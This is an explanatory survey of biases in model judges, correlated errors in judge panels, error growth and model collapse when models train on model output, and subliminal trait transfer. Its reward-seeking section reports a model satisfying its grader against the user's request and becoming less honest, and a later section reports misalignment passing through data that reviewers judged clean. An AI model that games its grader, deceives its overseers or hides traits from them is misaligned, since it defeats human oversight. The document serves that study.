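Mukherjee and Sitaram count self-preference among the documented biases of model judges. It is harder to test than position or length bias because a judge that often picks its own answers may simply write good ones, so the test needs people or some other outside standard for comparison. Developers have the judge and an unrelated model answer the same prompts, remove the names, and ask both the judge and a group of people to choose the better answers. If the judge picks its own answers 62% of the time and people pick them 55% of the time, the excess is 7 percentage points. Developers can then have a third, unrelated model judge the same answers. If it also picks the first judge's answers 62% of the time, the excess probably reflects a preference that models share. If it picks them 55% of the time, the first judge is favouring its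 own answers.

The test for lineage works the same way but uses more models. Two models share a lineage when one was developed from the other, learned from its output, or started from the same base model. Developers take several judge models and several writer models, measure how much more often each judge picks each writer's output than people do, and check whether that excess is larger when the judge and writer are related. JudgeBiasBench tests neither of these preferences, so a good result on it does not rule them out.

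In the running example, model A writes both answers in every pair, so B can't favour one model over another. It could still favour the answer that sounds more like its own writing. The risk is greater when B decides whether C is better than A, or chooses among examples from several teacher models, including one related to B. Chen and colleagues' monitor for cheating was the same model as the agents it monitored, and such a monitor may tend to accept reasoning it would have used itself.

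### Why adding judges helps little

If B were part of a panel with eight models from other developers, a majority vote might cancel out each model's quirks. This works to the extent that the models misjudge different pairs.

The effect is easy to calculate. Let $e_j$ be 1 when judge $j$ is wrong about a pair and 0 when it is right. Suppose that each of the $k$ judges' errors has variance $s^2$, and that the errors of any two judges have correlation $r$. The variance of the panel's average error is then

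$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} e_j\right) = \frac{1}{k^2}\left[k s^2 + k(k-1)\,r s^2\right] = \frac{s^2}{k}\left[1 + (k-1)r\right]$$

The $k s^2$ comes from the judges taken singly, and the other term from the $k(k-1)$ ways of matching one judge with another. With $n$ independent judges, the variance would be $s^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

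$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

Nine judges count as nine votes if their errors are uncorrelated, and as one if they always fail together. If the correlation between their errors is $r = 0.45$, they count as $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.45) = 9/4.6$, or about 2 effective votes. As the panel grows, this number approaches $1/r$, so even 100 judges would be worth only about 2.2 votes. The number of effective votes reflects how much the judges' errors overlap, not how many errors they make, so two effective votes from excellent judges can be worth more than six from poor ones.

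Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation for nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In two of the three datasets, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the third, it picks the more plausible of two explanations. Kohli used 1,000 items from each dataset and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer.

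On the first dataset, the average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 independent votes. They were worth 2.35 and 2.48 on the other two datasets, and 2.0 on RewardBench, a benchmark where the judge compares two answers, as B does. On the three datasets with 100 labels per item, human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, so people's errors overlap too, but much less.

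Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates should have reached about 94% accuracy on the first dataset. The panel reached 72.0%, while its best member scored 71.8% alone. On the other two datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that expected from independent judges, even when Kohli gave them the correct answers. A panel can still be useful if nobody knows which judge is best, since earlier research found that panels beat the average judge.

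Unanimity was also weaker evidence of correctness than it might seem. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. Suppose developers ran such a panel on the running example and sent people only the pairs its judges disagreed on. At the same rates, about 3,190 of the 10,000 pairs would pass without human review, and about 290 of those would be mislabelled.

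Items that are hard for everyone explain only a small part of why the judges fail together. When Kohli simulated independent judges that found the same items hard, difficulty explained only 6.8% of the accuracy gap, or 13.5% with a finer grading of difficulty. A stronger objection is that the items come from a collection made to study human disagreement. Where 55 people chose one label and 45 another, it is harsh to call a model wrong for choosing the second.

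### How many people 32 judges are worth

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, answered that objection by comparing the panel with the whole spread of human opinion. They used the same three collections, each with 1,000 items and 100 human labels per item, but a larger and newer panel of 32 models from ten developers, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3.

The first measure was Kohli's, which counts each verdict as right or wrong. By this measure, the 32 judges were worth 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective votes on the three tasks. Using more than three times as many judges, most of them newer, gave no improvement.

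Their second measure asks how closely the panel's votes reproduce the human ones. Suppose 60 of 100 people choose the first label, 30 the second and 10 the third. A single person drawn at random gives only one label, and the expected squared distance between that label and the full spread is

$$1 - (0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2) = 0.54$$

The average of $m$ people drawn at random has an expected squared distance of $0.54/m$. Li and colleagues calculated this over all the items and found how many people it would take to match the panel's error. On the first task, one random person would have an average error of about 0.454 and the panel of 32 judges had 0.197, so the panel was equivalent to 2.30 people. It was equivalent to 3.75 and 3.44 people on the other two tasks. Four people chosen at random would therefore reproduce the range of human opinion better than all 32 models together did.

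Adding more judges to the panel would help little. If they resembled the existing ones, the three figures would level off at 2.39, 3.99 and 3.66. The researchers also tested a somewhat different panel of 32 models on 1,000 online comments, each of which at least 50 people had rated for toxicity. That panel was worth about 1.5 people. This is worrying for anyone who wants models to judge harmful content on behalf of a varied public, although the result comes from a single dataset.

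Choosing panel members well helped more than adding members. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and searched for better panels by swapping at most two members. The best swaps removed judges ranked between first and sixth, whose errors largely duplicated those of other members, and brought in judges ranked between 15th and 32nd. In all eight cases (four datasets and two panel sizes), the new panel was equivalent to 11% to 33% more people than the original on the second measure. Accuracy also rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and a third measure, of how many different directions the judges' errors take, rose by 25% to 56%.

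These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose and scored the panels on the same items. They are also modest in absolute terms, with the largest taking a panel of seven from the equivalent of about 2.6 people to 3.4. Panels that mixed developers did better on some tasks than on others, so using judges from different companies doesn't guarantee independence. A developer needs human labels for at least some items to find out which judges make the same errors.

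Both studies use short texts with a single label for each, so they provide little evidence about long answers with a checkable result, where a random person's opinion may be the wrong standard. A panel of models could judge such answers better than a panel of people, or the models could share a mistake that only a specialist would notice.

### Judging research proposals

Some judgements have no agreed answer to check against. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. This matters when AI agents in a pipeline choose what to investigate, because a poor choice at the start can waste all the work that follows.

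Baig and colleagues' main problem was getting people to agree. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and four safety researchers per research question scored them from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Estimated agreement between the scorers was 53% before discussion. It was 68% after discussion, counting only judgements they felt strongly about. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread the proposal. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs with estimated human agreement of 77%.

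The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance, so guessing could plausibly explain their scores. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both very strong at practical tasks, scored close to chance. The benchmark has only 92 pairs, so each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, which is too imprecise to rank the models reliably. The gap between the best model and the researchers is larger than that margin, but Baig and colleagues think future models could close it.

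It is debatable how far the result extends. A reader commenting on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers and Fable 5 both had too few resources to judge the proposals. The reader estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and said that Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. The labels also record only which proposal researchers preferred, and nobody ran the projects to see which turned out better. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the proposals addressed different questions. When both proposals addressed the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one answered it.

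Models do much better when they can learn from results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended research problems and had each design a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent carried out. The best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The model also cost about a thirtieth as much per run. This is compatible with the TASTE finding because in TasteVal a bad idea soon produces a bad result and the model can try something else, while in TASTE the model has to recognise a bad idea on paper. The TASTE task is closer to what a developer asks of B when the specification is that an answer should be wise or honest.

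### When the model learns what its judge wants

These tests treat the judge as an observer, but in training B's verdicts also shape C, and C may learn something about B. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a project of OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, measured reward-seeking, which it defines as a trained model trying to satisfy its grader even against the wishes of its user or developer. In one example, someone asked a late training version of a model for a random odd number, and a stray block of data in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

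Reading a model's reasoning for such cases is unreliable, because it can act on a belief without writing it down. Nor is it enough to tell the model in a prompt what the grader likes, since it may not believe the claim. So the researchers changed the model's beliefs by training:

1. They picked two interchangeable ways of writing code in Python, list comprehensions and for-loops.
2. They trained one copy of the model on invented articles and textbooks according to which graders reward comprehensions and users prefer for-loops.
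3. They trained a second copy on the opposite facts.
4. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and counted how often each used comprehensions.

The grader gap is the rate at which the first copy uses comprehensions minus the rate at which the second does. If the rates are 70% and 30%, the gap is 40 points and the model follows its grader rather than the user. A model that followed the user would have a negative gap. The copies read opposite facts, but both read about both styles, so the gap can't be explained by reading about comprehensions merely making a model more likely to use them.

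Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The grader gap grew from the early versions to the late ones, whether the grader was set against the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU regulation. When they set two of those three against each other, the gap stayed small. Reinforcement learning had made the model more responsive to its grader in particular and hardly changed how it treated other authorities.

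The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then can't finish the task without it. In another, it faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a regulatory report. The late version's honesty depended heavily on whether its training documents had described a grader that rewards honesty or one that rewards finishing the task, while the early version's depended on this much less.

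The researchers checked the method on models whose leanings they already knew. Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on its rewards. The gap was 86 points in that version and 33 in the ordinary one. The researchers also trained three models, each to flatter a different target (the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership), and on short Python tasks the method identified the right target each time. The 33-point gap in the ordinary model suggests that some deference to graders is common, so changes in the gap are more informative than its absolute size.

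o3 is an old model by now, and the versions tested had not gone through the safety training that OpenAI gives before release. The result doesn't show how strongly any released model seeks reward. It does weaken one way of checking C. If C has learned to give B what B rewards, a high score from B could mean that C follows the specification, or that C has learned B's mistakes along with its correct verdicts. Another judge with similar biases can't tell these apart, and neither can a human-labelled test if C behaves well only when it believes someone is grading honesty.

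## How do errors grow when one model trains the next?

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) traces a verbal habit from a reward into training data and on to a later model. In November 2025, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar. OpenAI looked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to check for those words too. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

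The company did not find the rise especially alarming at first. A few months later, staff and users noticed a bigger rise with GPT-5.4, and this time the analysts found a pattern. ChatGPT let users choose a personality for the model. Responses in the "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in other responses.

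Part of the reason was that the prompt behind that personality asked for playful language, and the rest came from training. OpenAI's staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers with and without creature words that models had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning. Although nobody had intended it, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the answers with creature words, and did so in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

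The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but over the course of training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without that prompt. OpenAI explains the spread as a loop:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the high-scoring answers happen to contain a goblin.
3. The model writes the word more often during training.
4. Developers reuse some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
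5. The model trained on them becomes even more likely to write the word.

GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause of the goblin mentions. Its fine-tuning data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins, and the model family had also started mentioning raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. In March 2026 the company retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out training data that contained creature words, but this came too late for GPT-5.5. Employees testing that model in Codex noticed the goblins immediately and added a prompt instruction to suppress them. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

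OpenAI has not published an experiment that separates the two routes, so nobody outside can tell how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from reused answers and how much from the reward itself. The case is still useful because the error was so easy to see. No benchmark score dropped. Users, a researcher and employees spotted it by reading, and once they had a word to count, they could follow it through the pipeline. If the reward had slightly favoured overconfident advice about medicines, there would have been no single word to search for. (A trait can even pass through data that shows no trace of it, which is a harder problem for reviewers.)

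### A simple model of error growth

In the running example, the same thing would happen if judge B slightly favored answers with some irrelevant feature. Those answers would win more often, C would learn to produce the feature, and C would then write the next 10,000 pairs. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how fast the bias can grow, though real training is messier.

Suppose that a share $e_0$ of the pairs in the first round contains some systematic error. Each round of training multiplies the error by a growth factor $g$, and a check then removes a share $c$ of it. After $n$ rounds, the remaining share is

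$$e_n = e_0\,[g(1-c)]^n$$

Start with an error in 1% of pairs, or 100 of the 10,000, and let $g = 1.3$. Without a check, the error reaches 2.9% after four rounds, or about 290 pairs. If a check removes half of it each round ($c = 0.5$), it falls to 0.18%, or about 18 pairs. Removing a fifth each round is not enough, because the error still grows by 4% a round. It shrinks only if $g(1-c)$ is below 1, which means

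$$c > 1 - \frac{1}{g}$$

For $g = 1.3$, the check has to remove more than 23% of the error every round, and for $g = 2$, it has to remove more than half. If $g$ is below 1, the error shrinks without any check.

A reward that favours the error increases $g$, as in the goblin case. So does using a model's answers at several stages of training, or using a judge that shares the writer's habits. Continuing from the last round's weights can also increase $g$, because changes to the model build up. Mixing in data from outside the loop, restarting each round from the same early model, and using a reward that penalises the error all reduce $g$.

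A check rarely catches all errors equally well, and the formula can then underestimate how many remain. Suppose reviewers can see half of the initial 1% and remove 90% of that half each round, but can't see the other half at all. They remove 45% of all errors in the first round, and at that rate the formula predicts a total of 0.26% after four rounds. Instead, the visible half almost disappears while the invisible half grows to 1.43%. The reviewers would find fewer errors every round and could easily conclude that the data was getting cleaner.

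B can also put the same error back each time. If it adds an amount $a$ per round, the error no longer falls to zero. As long as $g(1-c)$ is below 1, it settles at

$$\frac{a}{1 - g(1-c)}$$

With $g = 1.3$, $c = 0.5$ and half a percentage point of new error per round, the error rate settles at about 1.4%. More rounds of the same checking won't lower it, but correcting B will.

### How rare cases vanish

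Models can also lose quality or variety over generations of training on model output. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., *Nature*, 2024) describes this effect, known as model collapse. Early on, the models lose rare cases from the original data. Later, their output bears little resemblance to that data and often varies much less.

The main cause is sampling. Suppose one in 10,000 of a model's conversations concerns a rare reaction to a medicine, and the next model trains on 10,000 of them. On average the sample contains one such conversation, but the chance that it contains none is

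$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 37\%$$

In the simplest version of the mathematics, each model exactly reproduces the frequencies in the sample it is trained on. A kind of case that drops out of one sample can never return, because no later model has an example to learn from. The other frequencies drift up and down by chance until only one kind of case is left. The chance that a given kind is the one left equals its original share, so one that began at 0.01% has a 99.99% chance of eventually disappearing.

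Errors can grow this way even when no judge is biased. Random errors in B's labels partly cancel out when C trains on all of them, but sampling errors build up across generations because each model learns from the previous model's output, including its sampling errors. Shumailov and colleagues name two further causes: a model may be too limited to represent the data, and the training procedure may not find the best fit.

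Researchers tested how errors grow across generations using OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it continue passages from those articles, and trained the next model on the continuations. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The model trained on real text scored 34, and later models trained on generated text scored 20 to 28 points worse. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in each generation's training data, performance fell only slightly. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about architecture, with some mistakes. The ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

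Image generators drift in a similar way. In *On the Dangers of Bootstrapping Generation for Continual Learning and Beyond*, Zverev, Koepke and Henriques (2025) trained image generators once on real pictures of flowers and then repeatedly on generated ones. The output moved steadily away from the real pictures.

### What keeping the original data changes

Most of these experiments discard all or nearly all of the original data after the first round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected that developers usually add new data to what they already have. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size, and a fresh model then trained either on the new stories alone or on all the stories so far. Test error rose over the generations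 for every model they tried when new stories replaced old ones, but it stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated.

In a control experiment, the researchers trained models only on newly generated stories but increased their number to match the larger dataset. The models still got worse, although more slowly, so the larger dataset alone doesn't explain the difference.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also worked out the result for linear models, where the error after $n$ rounds is proportional to a simple sum.

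| Training data | Sum | After 10 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data replace old | $1 + 1 + 1 + \dots$ | 10 | Grows without limit |
| Only new data, in growing amounts | $1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots$ | 2.9 | Grows without limit, but slowly |
| New data added to all earlier data | $1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots$ | 1.5 | Never exceeds 1.65 |

The last row stays small because the newest data make up a shrinking share of the total. In round ten they are a tenth of the total, so their error is weighted by a tenth and their squared error by a hundredth.

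This is a good answer to the claim that collapse is inevitable, but a model can lose rare cases even when its average error is bounded. When the researchers repeated the experiment with generated faces, the error kept rising slowly even though they kept all the data. The later faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories had disappeared. The "real" data in the language experiment was also synthetic, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original TinyStories. Keeping a fixed set of data stops models from drifting away from it, whether people or models wrote it, but also preserves any mistakes it contains.

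Fresh data in every round gives stronger protection. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, studied the type of model behind most image generators. If a share $\alpha$ of each round's training data is fresh and real, an error made $m$ generations ago keeps only a fraction

$$(1-\alpha)^{2m}$$

of its original effect. With 10% fresh data, an error from four generations back keeps 43% of its effect. With 50%, it keeps 0.4%. Each generation also makes new errors, so the total doesn't vanish unless those get smaller too. If they stay constant, they add up to roughly 5.3 times one generation's error with 10% fresh data, and 1.3 times with 50%. The formula holds only when the error in each generation is small, and Khelifa and colleagues did not test it on language models.

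### What a verifier adds, and where it stops helping

In the running example, B selects which of A's answers C learns from, so C doesn't train on a random sample of them. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses the effects of such selection. In the paper, a model generates data, a verifier (a person or another model) accepts or rejects each item, and the first model trains again on the accepted items.

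Their analysis covers linear regression, which estimates a set of true coefficients $\theta^\star$. The verifier uses its own values for them, $\theta_c$, and accepts data that fit those values closely enough. Its bias is the distance between $\theta_c$ and $\theta^\star$. In a single round, filtering removes some of the random error caused by having little real data, but adds some of the verifier's bias. The model improves if the first effect is larger.

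Over many rounds, the model's estimate moves towards the verifier's idea, whether or not that idea is right. If $d_k$ is the expected squared distance between the two after $k$ rounds, then

$$d_k \le \rho^{2k} d_0 + \text{sampling noise}$$

Here $\rho$ is a number between 0 and 1, so the distance to the verifier shrinks with every round $k$. The noise also disappears if the amount of accepted data keeps growing. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence without changing the endpoint.

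This can look like success at first. Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 50% of pairs and B prefers it in 55%, while the first model, trained on too few examples, prefers it in only 40%. If each round closes 30% of the gap to B, the model moves to 44.5%, 47.7% and then 49.9%, which almost matches people's preferences. The next two rounds take it to 51.4% and 52.5%, and it eventually approaches 55%. A developer who compared the model with human labels only in the first three rounds would see steady improvement and have no reason to stop.

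Yi and colleagues found early gains followed by a plateau in real models too. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then used a verifier trained on 60,000 real digits to keep the most realistic 10% of its output. They repeated this for 40 rounds. The generator reached 21.2 on a standard measure of distance from real images, close to the 17.6 reached by a generator trained directly on all 60,000 digits. Without the verifier, its output degraded badly. With verifiers trained on fewer real digits, the generator plateaued early or got worse. So the improvement came from the real digits, which influenced the generator through the verifier's choices.

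A repeat of the test used a small language model to write news summaries and kept only the one-eighth that best matched the reference summaries. Over 15 rounds, the scores rose and then levelled off, while without selection they did not improve. That verifier had access to the right answers, which B usually doesn't.

A verifier with a narrow view can do harm, not just stop helping. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) considered hospitals and banks that can't pool their records and so judge generated data against their own. If a hospital mostly treats older patients, its verifier will tend to reject realistic records of children. Qiao and colleagues proved that, for normally distributed data, repeatedly keeping the items closest to such limited reference data shrinks variety towards zero, quickly at first and then more slowly.

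This happens even if the hospital keeps all its earlier data, including real records. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply, because it assumes that each model adds an unselected sample of its output. Selection keeps adding the same narrow kind of data until the original, more varied data is a negligible share of the total. As a first remedy, Qiao and colleagues had several institutions build a shared reference without exchanging raw records, which reduced the loss. In the running example, the people who choose examples for testing or instructing B also help decide which subjects survive several rounds.

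### Medical records over four generations

The errors in *Nature*'s jackrabbit example are obvious. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) examines a case where errors could be harder to notice and do more harm. Hospitals increasingly use AI to draft medical records, and developers may later train new models on those records.

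The researchers fine-tuned a language model on authentic records and had it write synthetic ones. They then trained four more generations, each only on the output of the one before. Each generation started from the same base model, so any decline came from the data and not from changes building up in the weights. When they did this with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and 216,307 radiology reports, the vocabulary fell from 12,078 distinct words to about 200. Masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in the sampled output.

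With a larger and newer model, Qwen3-8B, and 1,000 records of glaucoma patients, the vocabulary grew instead, from 11,195 words to 37,456. Most of the added vocabulary was irrelevant, and terms for types of glaucoma became 78.5% rarer, but an automatic check that counted distinct words would have recorded an improvement.

In another experiment, a model wrote reports on 9,781 chest X-rays. It always saw the real images, but from the second round on it learned only from generated reports. The share of reports that declared "no acute findings" despite a critical abnormality rose from 13.3% to 40.3% over four generations. The model left out more real findings but didn't invent more than before, and the share of critical findings it detected fell from 80% to 8%. The overall trend is more trustworthy than the figures for single conditions, some of which conflict. Detection of collapsed lungs falls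 to 30% in one analysis, while in another the model reports a collapsed lung in 95% of all images.

Two physicians edited 100 generated discharge summaries until they were fit for use. They had to change 57% of the text from the model trained on authentic summaries, 65% in the next generation, and 88% in the last two generations. Even the best of these models wrote poor summaries, so the experiment is better evidence of how decline proceeds in a weak system than of what would happen in a current one.

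He and colleagues then tested remedies, again with GPT-2. They trained each generation on 5,000 reports and measured its perplexity on real reports. Perplexity was about 5.4 at the start.

| Training data in each generation | Perplexity on real reports after four generations |
|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 211.5 |
| Synthetic only, growing to 25,000 reports | 346.6 |
| 25% real | 8.2 |
| 50% real | 6.8 |
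| 75% real | 6.2 |

Adding more synthetic data worsened perplexity, and the first quarter of real data produced most of the improvement. But perplexity doesn't measure variety. With 25% real data, the reports the models generated still used only 43 different words. A filter raised this to 93 by keeping the synthetic reports closest to the real ones and prioritising the most unusual real reports. Given Qiao and colleagues' result, prioritising unusual reports matters because selecting only for closeness would have favoured ordinary cases.

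The experiment is close to a worst case, because hospitals are unlikely to replace all their records with generated ones, and doctors would correct some of the mistakes. He et al. acknowledge that real contamination would probably be more gradual, but they doubt that busy doctors would catch every error, since the reports stay fluent as they become less accurate.

### Gender gaps under two training regimes

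Training on model output can also strengthen a bias the model already has. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) studied this with 27,752 short professional biographies, spread evenly over 28 occupations. A small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, was trained on these biographies and then on biographies it had written in part or in full. In the "seeded" version, the model received the first 30 tokens of a real biography and wrote the rest, so about half of the text was synthetic. In the "few-shot" version, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three real examples.

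In one regime, the model trained on newly generated biographies each round but always restarted from the same early version. In the other, it continued from the previous round's weights. A control model trained repeatedly on the human-written biographies.

In the bias test, the model chose between two occupations for a real biography, such as nurse and physician. The table shows the typical gap between its accuracy for men and for women across the 28 occupations, in percentage points.

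| Training | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – |
| Seeded, restarting | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Seeded, continuing | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Few-shot, restarting | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |
| Few-shot, continuing | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |

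In the control row, repeated training alone didn't widen the gap, so the synthetic text probably did. Many of the changes followed existing stereotypes. For example, in the seeded, continuing regime, the model was 9 points less likely to recognise a male nurse than a female one at the start, and 43 points less likely by the end.

The widening gap was hard to detect with ordinary measures. After one round of seeded training with a restart, the gap had grown by more than 4 points, while accuracy on occupations and on a test of general knowledge had hardly changed. In the continuing regime, perplexity on the training data kept improving as the gap widened.

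It is harder to say which regime is worse. With seeded text, the final gap was 1.5 points larger when the model continued from its previous weights, but the figures sometimes jump by more than 4 points from one round to the next. With few-shot text, the continuing model's gap shrank again after the second round, but a gap can shrink because a model fails everyone more equally. The model's accuracy on occupations fell from 80% to 72%, and it did no better than guessing on general knowledge. The model was very small, and nobody filtered its output, so the size of the effect in a current pipeline is unknown.

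### When errors fade, level off or grow

These cases give a rough idea of realistic values for $g$. The estimates below use only the first and last figures in each case and assume steady growth between them, although the gender gap clearly didn't grow steadily.

| Error | Rise | Growth factor $g$ | Share a check would have to remove each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of goblins in ChatGPT | 175% over one release | 2.75 | 64% |
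| False reassurance in X-ray reports | 13.3% to 40.3% over four generations | 1.32 | 24% |
| Gender gap (seeded, continuing) | 13.2 to 19.4 points over five rounds | 1.08 | 7% |

A check can reach even the highest of these thresholds if people can recognise the error. Removing two thirds of the mentions of goblins takes little more than a word search and someone to read the doubtful cases, since most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate. If the check can't detect an error, $c$ is zero, and even a growth factor of 1.08 doubles the error in nine rounds.

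An error fades when information from outside the loop, such as fresh human data or a verifier with access to the right answer, corrects it faster than training amplifies it. The error levels off when correction is steady but a source such as a biased judge keeps reintroducing it. The judge's bias then determines the level at which the error settles, however many rounds follow. The error grows when training rewards it, or when new output replaces the original data and every check misses the same mistakes.

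In one pipeline, some errors can shrink while others persist or grow. C may make fewer arithmetic mistakes each round because a program checks the sums, keep the same bias toward long answers because B has it, and gradually get worse at questions about medicines for children because few pairs mention them. Its average score could rise throughout. People therefore have to track important errors separately before the next model starts training, using labels and test cases that A, B and C had no part in producing. OpenAI found the source of the goblins within months, but GPT-5.5 was already learning from them by then.

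## What can reviewers miss when they read the data?

OpenAI's staff could count and filter out the word "goblin" once they knew to look for it, but other traits leave no word to search for. Cloud, Le and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a model can come to prefer owls by training only on numbers from a teacher model that prefers them. The title refers to this effect, in which a student model picks up a trait of its teacher from data that has no apparent connection with that trait.

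### Owls in the numbers

The main experiment had five steps:

1. The researchers took GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, and told it in its system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) that it loved owls. This was the teacher.
2. They asked the teacher to continue sequences of numbers, such as 285, 574, 384.
3. They threw out every answer that broke a strict format, so that only number sequences remained.
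4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on these sequences, without the owl prompt. This was the student.
5. They asked the student about its favourite animal in many different ways.

The student named the teacher's favourite animal more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release for the version that *Nature* published in April 2026. A control student, trained on numbers from the same model without a favourite animal, named that animal 12% of the time, so fine-tuning on numbers can't explain the difference by itself. The effect also appeared with other animals and with trees, and when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

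Cloud and colleagues then used a misaligned teacher, one that tended to give harmful answers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its sequences, but the student still became misaligned. In a more realistic version, a misaligned teacher wrote step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. The researchers kept only solutions that reached the right answer and contained no sign of misalignment, so someone reviewing the dataset would have seen only correct mathematics. The student still became misaligned, while students of ordinary teachers did not.

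The researchers also tried to find the traits in the data. They asked language models to classify the examples, put examples into a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the trait, and inspected many of them by hand. The two automated methods weren't reliable, and the human readers found no sign of the traits.

### Why the starting point matters

Part of the explanation is a theorem about a teacher and student that start from the same weights. In outline, let $\delta$ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. On a number prompt, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\delta$, where $J$ records how strongly the output responds to each weight. Training the student to imitate the teacher reduces this difference. One small step changes the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J\delta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Multiplying that step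 by $\delta$ shows how far it goes in the teacher's direction:

$$\delta \cdot \left(\eta J^\top J\delta\right) = \eta\,\|J\delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never leads away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about.

For example, suppose acquiring a trait raised a teacher model's two weights by 0.3 and 0.1. If the number output rises by 1 per unit of the first weight and falls by 2 per unit of the second, it changes by $0.3 - 0.2 = 0.1$. The student's step is then proportional to $(0.1, -0.2)$. Its second weight moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the dot product of the two changes, $0.3 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.01$, is still positive. If the teacher acquired its trait through a small training step, the student's step will usually strengthen the same trait a little.

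The theorem covers one small training step, and real fine-tuning takes many. It also doesn't strictly apply to the owl teacher, which had the same weights as the student and differed only in its prompt. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for that case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A steering vector is a direction in a model's internal activations that changes the model's behaviour when researchers add it. They found that the student learns something close to a single steering vector from the teacher's output. Traits that a model represents only weakly may then fail to transfer, because the vector carries little meaning.

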